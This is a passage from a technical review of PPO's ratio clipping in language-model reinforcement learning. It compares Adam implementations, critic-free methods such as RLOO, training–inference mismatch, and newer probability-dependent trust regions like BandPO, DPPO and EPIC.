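With PyTorch's version of Adam, the clip acted 4.4 times as often and the KL divergence was about six times as large. The sample may have been small, since all three clip fractions are exact multiples of 1/1,536 and 64 continuations of 24 tokens contain 1,536 tokens. If so, the first two fractions represent only 7 and 31 tokens. The third column is still a good check, because changing one formula removed almost all of the difference.

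That formula concerns $\varepsilon$, the small constant in Adam's denominator. Adam's running averages $m$ and $v$ start at zero, so the optimizer has to correct them in the early steps. The two libraries apply this correction differently:

$$\text{TensorFlow: } \Delta\theta = -\alpha_t\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}, \qquad \text{PyTorch: } \Delta\theta = -\alpha_t\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}.$$

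In both, $\alpha_t$ is the corrected learning rate, $t$ is the number of steps so far, and $\beta_2$ sets how slowly $v$ changes. At the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, PyTorch multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 0.03 at the first step and by 0.8 at the thousandth. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore shrinks the early steps much less in PyTorch.

The difference is largest for weights with small gradients. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, a weight whose first gradient is also 0.00001 moves by half the learning rate in PyTorch but by only 3% of it in TensorFlow. A weight with a gradient of 0.01 moves by nearly the full learning rate in both.

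The clip was on in all these runs, but it didn't make up for the larger steps. In the original program, the small steps kept the policy close to the old one. The most extreme ratios were only just outside the clip range, so the clip had little effect.

With the smallest GPT-2 model, the two versions of Adam performed about the same, but with GPT-2 XL, the largest, PyTorch's version caused much larger early spikes in the KL divergence from the reference model. In one run on the sentiment task, the divergence reached 17.5 nats, against a target of 6, even though both the clip and the adaptive KL penalty were active.

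### Training without the clip

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO guards against large, noisy updates that are rare when training starts from a pretrained model. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability at most positions, and the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary had over 90%. This concentration also limits how often the clip can act, because a token whose probability under the old policy was above 0.83 can't reach a ratio of 1.2.

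They trained Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained Llama on the dialogues. The learning rate was 0.000001, and the optimizer took two steps per batch, so the clip could act on only half of the steps. On average, it affected less than 5% of the loss per batch throughout training, for every combination of model and dataset. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had found over 30% of ratios outside the clip range at the end of an update on three simulated-robot tasks.

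When Ahmadian and colleagues turned off clipping for both the ratio and the value loss, the reward curve hardly changed. They then removed the ratio as well and set $\lambda$ to 1, which leaves the plain policy gradient with a learned critic. This method, which they call Vanilla PG, earned slightly higher reward than PPO. Part of the gain probably came from the change in $\lambda$, because in a separate comparison with $\lambda$ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, the reward fell with each reduction.

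They also tested two methods that have no critic, no clip and no credit for individual tokens. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, treats the whole response as one action. Its advantage is the response's reward, including the KL penalty, minus a running average of all earlier rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

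$$\hat{A}_i = R(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R(x, y_j).$$

If four responses get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, subtracting the average of the other three rewards from each gives the good responses an advantage of $1 - 1/3 = 0.67$ and the bad ones −0.67. Because this average excludes the response's own reward, subtracting it reduces noise in the gradient without adding bias. GRPO subtracts the average of all four rewards, which gives 0.5 and −0.5, and then divides by the rewards' standard deviation.

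GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with human-written summaries or with the preferred responses in the dialogue data. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
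| Vanilla PG | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

PPO came last in every column. Its very low score with Llama looks like a failed run, because its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for Vanilla PG and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, which put very short ones at a disadvantage. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The table shows that simpler methods can match or beat PPO on human preferences. It can't show that the clip caused PPO's lower scores, because the other methods also lack the clipped value loss and $\lambda$ below 1. The reward curve, which hardly changed without the clip, is better evidence of the clip's effect.

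A year earlier, Zheng and colleagues had tried several clip ranges on their dialogue model and found that the choice had little effect on the results. Clipping also stabilized training less well than a KL constraint. Training fluctuated at the start with every KL penalty weight they tried, and the fluctuations disappeared only when they used importance sampling to correct for the difference between the policy that generated the stored responses and the current policy. In their setting, this correction seems to have mattered more than the clip range.

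### Newer tests

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) agrees with these results. It trained two models on olympiad mathematics problems, with and without the clip, using SRPO, a relative of GRPO, and one pass over each batch. Across ten benchmarks per model, the version with the clip did worse in 14 of the 20 comparisons, better in 4 and the same in 2. However, the 20 comparisons come from only one pair of runs per model, so a single lucky run could have decided many of them.

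Çağatan and colleagues tested heavier reuse in GRPO runs with the verl library. Splitting each batch into as many as eight minibatches didn't make training collapse, but making eight passes over the same batch made it unstable. Both schedules take eight steps per batch, so the last step is the same number of updates from the old policy. But eight passes use each response in all eight steps instead of just one, so an error in its reward does more harm. Four passes were stable alone, but some runs collapsed when they combined four passes with more minibatches.

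In Çağatan and colleagues' experiments, the clip fraction rose with the number of passes, and the runs that collapsed did so with the clip on. The clip fraction also rose when they trained Llama 3 against a reward model, using PPO's clip with RLOO's advantages. A rising clip fraction is therefore a useful warning that the updates are getting too large, but it doesn't mean that the clip is controlling them. They compared the clip only with a quadratic penalty, so their experiments don't show how much sooner training would have collapsed with no limit at all.

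The clip affects some tokens disproportionately. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a GRPO run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after 50 steps. In responses with positive advantages, the tokens whose ratios most often exceeded an upper limit of 1.28 included "Wait", "Instead", "Since" and "Next", which often begin a new step in an argument. So even when the clip fraction is small, the clipped tokens may matter for the rest of the response. But the list also includes "the" and "1", and ranking by count favors common words.

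Outside language, the clip has clearer benefits. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) used PPO to fine-tune an image generator on three tasks, and runs with the clip reached higher rewards on all three. Without the clip, the reward rose at first but then became less stable, and the gap widened later in training. The clip can therefore help even when training starts from a pretrained model.

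### Two versions of the same model

The argument that the clip rarely matters assumes that the model being trained also generated the samples. In large systems, an inference engine such as vLLM generates the text, and a separate training program computes the gradients. The two programs can compute different probabilities for the same token even when they use identical weights, which researchers call training–inference mismatch.

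Rounding error causes part of the disagreement. *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains that when numbers have limited precision, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and different programs add in different orders. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can't represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258. Many such differences inside the network change the final probabilities slightly. Quantization, which means storing the engine's weights at lower precision to save time, widens the gap.

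The other part of the mismatch arises because the engine generates responses with weights from some steps ago. This happens in asynchronous systems, where the engine keeps generating while the trainer updates the weights, so that neither has to wait for the other.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) therefore distinguishes three sets of probabilities: those of the current policy, those of the engine when it generated the text, and those that the trainer computes for the old policy. The term "old policy" now covers two different things, and the code has to choose which one to put in the denominator of the ratio. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the full correction into two factors:

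$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{q} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy's probability for the sampled token, $q$ is the engine's, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the one the trainer computes with the old weights. PPO clips the update ratio, and a separate weight can correct for the mismatch ratio. This weight corrects only the choice of the next token and leaves the prefixes as the engine generated them.

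The choice of denominator in the ratio can determine whether a token is inside or outside the clip range. Suppose the engine gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.300, and the trainer computes 0.306 with the same old weights. The trainer's weights have since changed, and its probability for "Canberra" was 0.40 at the start of this batch and is 0.42 now. If the denominator is the trainer's probability at the start of the batch, the ratio is 0.42/0.40 = 1.05 and the clip doesn't act. If the denominator is the 0.306 the trainer computed with the old weights, the ratio is 0.42/0.306 = 1.37, and the token has no gradient if its advantage is positive.

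### When the clip helps against mismatch

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested the two sources of mismatch separately in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, for 40 steps with three runs per method. One engine used current weights stored in 8 bits, while the other kept the initial weights at normal precision for the whole run.

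They measured how far each trained model was from one trained on fresh, matching samples. Distance is measured in units of the average KL divergence between two such models from separate runs, so a distance of 1 is ordinary variation between runs. PPO took four steps per batch, and the denominator of its ratio was the trainer's policy at the start of the batch. Before training, the model solved 8.2% of the puzzles.

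| Method | 8-bit engine: distance | 8-bit engine: solved | Outdated engine: distance | Outdated engine: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, matching samples | 1.0 | 46.5% | 1.0 | 46.5% |
| Plain policy gradient | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO without the clip | 336 | 0.0% | 534 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the clip | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |
| Importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
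| Importance sampling and centering | 1.1 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

With the 8-bit engine, PPO failed completely without the clip and solved 26.2% of the puzzles with it, which is the clearest case here of the clip preventing a language-model run from failing. But the plain policy gradient, which took one step per batch, did just as well. The clip prevented the harm from PPO's three extra steps per batch but did not correct the mismatch.

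The 8-bit engine's probabilities differed from the trainer's by about 0.02 nats per token, a ratio of about 1.02, well inside the clip range. This small error still matters because it biases every update. Suppose the engine gives "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" probabilities of 0.59, 0.31 and 0.10, and the trainer gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If every sampled token has the same advantage $A$, the average gradient on each logit is $A$ times the engine's probability minus the trainer's. That is $-0.01A$ for "Sydney" and $+0.01A$ for "Canberra", but both would be zero if the probabilities matched. The trainer therefore moves toward the engine's probabilities when $A$ is positive and away from them when $A$ is negative, in which case the gap can grow.

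Score centering removes this bias by subtracting the engine's average gradient at each position. Importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's, capped at 2. Both methods kept the model within ordinary variation when low precision was the only problem.

The outdated engine was harder to correct for because the error grew as the trainer's weights changed. Li and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which updates make the samples less representative, and the resulting bias makes the next updates worse. PPO's clip couldn't interrupt this loop because the ratio's denominator changed along with the trainer, so every batch started at a ratio of 1, however old the samples were.

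Marek and Ryabinin found the opposite pattern in their experiments, where PPO remained stable with outdated samples but collapsed with a quantized engine. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the ratio's denominator. If the denominator uses the engine's old weights, the clip acts on the policy's change since those weights. They tested this only as part of a larger method, DLC, which clips against those weights, applies centering, and copies the trainer's weights to the engine when the samples become too unrepresentative. With the outdated engine, DLC kept the distance at 1.9 and solved 31.7% of the puzzles. This result supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the denominator's effect. DLC also did no better than importance sampling with centering.

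In DLC, the effective sample size determines when to refresh the engine. It is one divided by the average squared ratio, and it estimates the share of the batch that is still useful after weighting. If all ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.2 and average 1, the effective sample size can't fall below 96%. In runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below 50% at step 11, when importance sampling began to fail. By step 30, the distance had reached 152. The clip alone didn't prevent collapse in this model either, but refreshing the engine did.

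These tests used small models and one kind of puzzle. The outdated engine was also an extreme case, because it fell further behind the trainer at every step unless a method refreshed it. Many asynchronous systems limit the age of their samples. Engineers can also reduce the mismatch at its source, for instance with programs that add numbers in a fixed order. Some mismatches have simpler causes, such as dividing the logits by the sampling temperature during generation but not during training. OpenAI's 2019 code did this in both. When Huang and colleagues left it out of the training step in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

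The learning rate also affects stability. *Beyond Precision* reports that importance-sampling corrections sometimes only delayed a collapse, and proposes a learning-rate schedule instead. In the runs with outdated samples, Li and colleagues found that halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps moved the weights about equally far. They cite a similar result for asynchronous GRPO, where training stayed stable up to a fixed product of the learning rate and the number of steps between refreshes, so at half the learning rate the engine could go about twice as many steps without new weights.

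## Does a limit on each token's ratio suit a large vocabulary and long responses?

PPO's clip applies the same relative limit to every token. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token's gradient disappears once its probability has risen or fallen by a fifth, whether the old policy gave it 0.9 or one in a million. Critics object that a change of a fifth greatly affects what the model writes when the probability is 0.9 but hardly affects it when the probability is one in a million.

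Suppose the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen from 0.001 to 0.003. Its ratio is 3, so clipping removes its gradient, although its probability has changed by only 0.002. Suppose also that the probability of a token with a negative advantage has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, just inside the clip range, so the gradient still lowers its probability, which has already fallen by 0.19. Other tokens now appear at that position one time in five instead of one time in a hundred. If the same happened at 50 positions in a response, the chance of getting the usual token at all of them would fall from 61% to about 1 in 70,000.

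In *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare the KL divergence that the clip allows across tokens with different probabilities. A token with old probability $p$ contributes about $\frac{1}{2}p(r-1)^2$ when its ratio $r$ is close to 1. A token that rises from 0.8 to its limit of 0.96 contributes 0.016 nats, while one that rises from 0.01 to its limit of 0.012 contributes 0.0002 nats, which is 80 times less.

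### A one-sample estimate of total variation

The total variation distance between two policies is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\right| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\,|r - 1|\,\right].$$

The total variation distance between two policies is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never choose the same token. A limit on this distance would use the average of $|r-1|$ over all tokens. PPO checks $|r-1|$ only for the token that the old policy sampled, which *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* calls a noisy single-sample estimate of the distance.

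A vocabulary of two tokens shows how noisy it can be. Suppose one token falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and the other rises from 0.01 to 0.20. The average of $|r-1|$ is 0.38, twice the distance of 0.19. But 99 samples in 100 give 0.19, which is inside the clip range, and the remaining one gives 19. Yao and colleagues give the variance as

$$\text{Var}\left(|r-1|\right) = \sum_a \frac{\left(\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\right)^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - \left(2D_{\text{TV}}\right)^2.$$

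In the example, the standard deviation is 1.87, about five times the average. Dividing by the old probability makes rare tokens the main source of noise, and together these tokens are fairly common. When Yao and colleagues sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of the text.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives direct evidence that the limit on rare tokens slows learning. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, then repeated the run without the upper or lower limit on tokens whose old probability was below 0.1. The reward rose considerably faster, and removing both limits worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then entropy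 collapsed and the reward dropped.

The evidence that the clip is too loose for common tokens is weaker. Another experiment in the same paper trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it was known to be able to solve, so a stable method should approach 100%. Training with importance weights and no limit collapsed. To prevent this, it was enough to block updates to tokens with negative advantages whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates, so a few large falls can ruin a run. However, a fall of 0.5 means a ratio of 0.5 or less, which is below the clip's lower limit of 0.8, so PPO would have blocked those updates too. The experiment shows that common tokens need a limit, but not that 0.8 is too low.

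### Raising only the upper limit

The simplest remedy is to keep the ratio and raise its upper limit. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, raises it from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. The change is meant to delay entropy collapse by letting the probability of unlikely tokens with positive advantages rise further.

Cai and colleagues object that raising the ratio's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 hardly helps the low-probability tokens it is meant for. A token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. A token with probability 0.8 was limited to 0.96 and can now rise all the way to 1, because $0.8 \times 1.28$ is more than 1.

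A likely token needs a much larger change in its logit to reach the limit than an unlikely one does, and the objection does not account for this. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012 takes a logit increase of 0.18, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.96 takes an increase of 1.79. The upper limit therefore acts mostly on less likely tokens, and raising it mostly benefits them. This would explain why such a small change in the limit has a visible effect on entropy.

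In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured that effect on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With the ordinary clip, entropy collapsed early and ended near 0.02. In the first 50 steps, up to 60% of clipped tokens had a probability below 0.2 and had reached the upper limit. DAPO's limits roughly halved the clip fraction and prevented the early collapse.

### Limits that depend on the token's probability

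BandPO sets different limits for each token. It starts from a maximum divergence $\delta$ between the old and new distributions and asks how far one token's probability could move within it. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that the extreme case scales all other tokens by the same factor, so the search over a whole vocabulary reduces to one equation. For the KL divergence that TRPO uses, the limits on $r$ for a token with old probability $p$ are the two solutions of

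$$-p\log r - (1-p)\log\frac{1-rp}{1-p} = \delta.$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, the value they recommend, a token with probability 0.001 can rise to about 0.054, and one with probability 0.99 can fall only to about 0.92. If total variation replaces KL divergence, the limits on the ratio are $1 \pm \delta/p$, where $p$ is the token's probability under the old policy. Cai and colleagues propose a similar rule, RIPO, with limits of $1 \pm \sqrt{\delta/p}$.

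BandPO's experiments used GRPO to train four models. Three of them had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's output. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, with 32 answers sampled per problem.

| Model | Clip at 0.2 | DAPO's limits | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
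| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

BandPO scored highest on every model, but its lead over DAPO's limits was under 2 points on three of them. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the lead depended on how $\delta$ was tuned. BandPO scored 20.4% at $\delta = 0.03$ and 20.3% at $\delta = 0.10$, both slightly below DAPO's limits. The comparison used only one pair of values for DAPO's limits.

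On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as the ordinary clip did, but almost none of them were rare tokens at the upper limit. Entropy ended near 0.2. Loosening BandPO's limits for common tokens to match DAPO's lowered average accuracy on all four models, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This supports the claim that common tokens need a tighter limit, though the differences are small.

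The KL version has no closed-form solution, so the training code must solve for the limits numerically or look them up in a precomputed table. It also uses the same $\delta$ for every token, though Li, Wang and colleagues note that a step in an argument may need a looser limit than routine grammar.

### Limiting the divergence directly

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which removes a token's gradient when the policy's distribution at that position has moved too far:

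$$m_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } (r_t - 1)\hat{A}_t > 0 \ \text{ and } \ D_t > \delta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Like PPO, DPPO never blocks an update that would bring a ratio back toward 1. Ideally $D_t$ would be the full divergence at that position, but storing the whole distribution for every token takes too much memory. The basic version therefore divides the vocabulary into the sampled token and everything else, which gives

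$$D_t = \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,|r_t - 1|,$$

the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

Yao and colleagues point out that limiting this change to $\delta$ is equivalent to limiting $|r_t - 1|$ to $\delta/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$. The basic version of DPPO therefore has the same limits as BandPO's total-variation version. At $\delta = 0.15$, which Yao and colleagues call the recommended value, the rules compare as follows.

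| Rule | Highest value for a token at 0.001 | Highest value for a token at 0.5 | Lowest value for a token at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.0012 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| DAPO | 0.0013 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| RIPO, $\delta = 0.02$ | 0.0055 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| BandPO with KL, $\delta = 0.05$ | 0.054 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| DPPO, $\delta = 0.15$ | 0.151 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

DPPO is stricter than PPO's lower limit only for tokens with a probability above 0.75. Below that it is looser, and a token with a probability below 0.15 can fall to zero. Like the ratio, the basic version misses probability that moves among tokens other than the sampled one. A second version tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately and would detect such a shift, but it performed about the same in training.

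The theory behind DPPO supplies the bound for responses of limited length that earlier trust-region results lacked. With no discounting and at most $T$ tokens, the expected reward $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ \ge\ L'(\pi_\theta) - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\left(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\right)^2,$$

where $L'$ is the gain that the token-level surrogate predicts, $\xi$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and $D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance in any state. This is a reason to limit total variation, but it doesn't justify a threshold of 0.15. For 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.15 makes the penalty about 45,000. To bring it below 0.1, the distance would have to be under 0.00023 in every state.

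The main experiments trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems, in five setups. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's limits and reached higher accuracy, while the other methods were often unstable and sometimes collapsed. The improvement depended on measuring $D_t$ from the probabilities the inference engine used to generate the text. When the denominator came from the training program instead, an otherwise stable DPPO run collapsed.

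Preference training also provides some evidence for DPPO, which raised the score from a learned reward model faster and further than GRPO did on both a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. A higher learned reward can be a sign of over-optimization, so an outside test matters more. On one such test, AlpacaEval, the Qwen3 model trained with DPPO won 80.9% of length-controlled comparisons.

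### Ratios for a prefix or a whole response

All these rules judge each position separately, but a long response depends on hundreds of earlier choices. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, show that the exact weight for a token's advantage is the ratio for the entire prefix up to and including that token:

$$r_t^{\text{pre}} = \prod_{k=1}^{t} r_k, \qquad J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_t r_t^{\text{pre}} A(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

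In the earlier "heads" and "tails" example, weighting by single-token ratios predicted no change in expected reward. If we weight by prefix ratios instead, the predicted change is a gain of 0.10 at the first choice and a loss of 0.12 at the second. The total of −0.02 is the true change, from 0.50 to 0.48.

The product of many ratios soon becomes extreme. If every ratio in a 1,000-token response is 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and if every ratio is 0.99, it is about 0.00004. The product can also become extreme when some ratios are above 1 and others below. Suppose the ratios have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the average squared ratio is 1.01. If the tokens vary independently, the average squared ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{1000}$, again about 21,000. The effective sample size is then about 1/21,000 of the batch, so a few responses would determine the whole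 update. Clipping the product to between 0.8 and 1.2 would remove the gradient from a large share of responses.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), another method from 2025, takes the geometric mean of the ratios instead:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log r_t\right).$$

Averaging keeps $s(y)$ close to 1, so the clip range for $s(y)$ has to be very narrow. Li, Wu and colleagues ran GSPO with limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004. At the upper limit, a 1,000-token response is 1.49 times as likely as before, and a 10,000-token response is about 55 times as likely.

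Every token in the response shares this one number, so the clip keeps or removes the whole response. If one token's probability triples in a 1,000-token response and nothing else changes, $s(y)$ is 1.0011. With a positive advantage, all 1,000 tokens then lose their gradients. If one token's probability triples and another's falls to a third of its old value, the changes cancel and $s(y)$ is 1.

EPIC, the method that Li, Wu and colleagues propose, uses the ratio of the prefix, so drift late in a response can't remove the gradients of earlier tokens. It measures the drift with $\phi(r) = r - 1 - \log r$, whose average over the old policy's samples is exactly the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over prefixes. The limits are the solutions of

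$$\bar{p}_t\,\phi\left(r_t^{\text{pre}}\right) = t\,\delta,$$

where $\bar{p}_t$ is the geometric mean of the old token probabilities in the prefix. The allowance grows with length, and $\delta$ is 0.0005 for the lower limit and 0.002 for the upper one. If $\bar{p}_t$ is 0.5, the prefix ratio can range from about 0.62 to 2.2 after 100 tokens and from about 0.16 to 6.9 after 1,000.

EPIC, however, uses the $t$-th root of the prefix ratio as the weight, to avoid the exact ratio's extreme values. This gives up the exact correction that motivated the method. The main remaining change is a different rule for deciding which tokens keep their gradients.

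Li, Wu and colleagues compared six methods on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with eight gradient steps per batch and three runs per method. The table shows the average accuracy of five of these methods on four sets of competition problems.

| Method | What the clip measures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token ratio, 0.8 to 1.2 | 28.7% |
| DAPO | Token ratio, 0.8 to 1.28 | 35.5% |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the response | 32.8% |
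| RIPO | Token ratio, limits set by probability | 33.0% |
| EPIC | Prefix ratio | 39.3% |

EPIC's lead is large, but DAPO, which changes only one number, scored higher than both GSPO and RIPO. The other methods ran with their published default limits, which may not suit this model or eight steps per batch. For each method, the table uses the checkpoint that scored best on these same problems, which inflates every method's score.

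Part of EPIC's advantage may be specific to mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Token ratios can jump if the choice of subnetworks changes between generation and training. Recording the choices and reusing them in training raised GRPO with DAPO's limits from 34.0% to between 36.4% and 36.8%, while EPIC reached 38.1% in the same comparison. EPIC also doesn't need memory to store the choices.

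### Keeping a gradient beyond the limit

Another group of methods addresses what happens after a token crosses the limit. Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO) is the name that Çağatan and colleagues give to their version of the parabola that Xie and colleagues tested on robots. The penalty multiplies the gradient of a token that is moving away from its old probability by

$$1 - \frac{|r_t - 1|}{\epsilon}.$$

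CFPO still uses the ratio, so the objection about rare and common tokens applies to it more strongly than to PPO. For the token that rose from 0.001 to 0.003, the factor at $\epsilon = 0.2$ is −9, which pushes its probability strongly back down, whereas PPO would have set the factor to zero. For the token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80, the factor is +0.04, so its probability continues to fall. Yao and colleagues show that the factor has no lower bound as the old probability approaches zero.

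DRPO, the method the paper proposes, replaces the factor with $1 - |\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}}|/\delta$. At $\delta = 0.15$, the factor is 0.99 for the rare token and −0.27 for the common one, so the rare token's probability can keep rising while the common token's is pushed back toward its old value. DRPO matched or beat the best of the other methods in six mathematics setups, where GRPO and the ratio-based parabola were often unstable. The paper gives DRPO's threshold as 12.5, but this may refer to a differently scaled setting. A probability can't change by more than 1, so with $\delta = 12.5$ in this formula the penalty would never reverse a gradient.

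In Çağatan and colleagues' training curves, CFPO's parabola did better when samples were reused many times, but the test results were more mixed. After training with sixteen passes per batch, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter base models broke down on MATH500 even with CFPO. With fewer passes, both did worse with CFPO than with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, partly because they more often left answers unfinished or switched languages.

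In preference training, CFPO preserved more of the original model's abilities than the clip did. The Llama 3 model's score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 59.6% to 47.0% with the clip and to 55.6% with CFPO. Its average on six general tests fell from 60.3% to 53.1% with the clip and to 57.7% with CFPO. Responses grew longer with the clip and stayed about the same length with CFPO. The reward also rose more slowly with the parabola, so CFPO may have preserved more abilities only because it changed the model less. A lower learning rate with the ordinary clip might have had the same effect, but Çağatan and colleagues kept the default settings for both methods.

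CISPO, which came out with the MiniMax-M1 model in 2025, caps the weight and keeps the gradient:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min(r_t, c)\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The code treats $\min(r_t, c)$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. For a token with a ratio of 3 and an advantage of +2, the factor multiplying $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0 in PPO, 6 without any limit, and 4 in CISPO if $c = 2$. CISPO therefore continues to raise the rare token's probability, but it doesn't limit how far that probability can rise. In the test on 1,460 solvable problems, CISPO collapsed sooner than the same method without the cap. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the cap biases training because it especially reduces the weight of rare tokens. CISPO also collapsed in one of the larger runs.

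### Comparing the reported gains

The methods can't be ranked from these papers, because each uses its own models, baselines and amount of sample reuse.

| Method | Main models | Baseline with a clip | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BandPO | Qwen and Llama, 1.5B to 8B | GRPO, with the ordinary clip and with DAPO's limits | None |
| DPPO | Qwen3, 8B and 30B | GRPO with DAPO's limits | Two models |
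| EPIC | Qwen3, 30B | GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and others | None |
| CFPO | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B; Llama 3, 8B | GRPO and RLOO with the usual clip | One model |

Results also differ between papers. Cai and colleagues report that RIPO improved on GRPO by up to 60% on one competition set and surpassed existing methods. In the *EPIC* comparison, RIPO performed worse than DAPO, although the two papers share four authors. The ratio-based parabola made training more stable when Çağatan and colleagues reused samples, but training often collapsed when Yao and colleagues used the parabola with low-precision arithmetic. Sample reuse and rounding errors cause different problems, so a limit that handles one may not handle the other.

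The competition sets are small too. AIME, which nearly all these papers use, has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Sampling many answers to each problem reduces the effect of randomness in the answers but doesn't increase the number of problems.

Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics with checkable answers, where a rare token that leads to a correct solution should become much more likely. But a learned reward model can be wrong about unusual text, and looser limits on rare tokens would let the policy exploit such an error faster. The preference runs with DPPO and CFPO are too few to show whether this happens. The experiments also computed advantages without a critic, usually giving every token in a response the same advantage, so they don't show how the new limits would work with PPO's token-by-token estimates.

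### When the ordinary clip is enough

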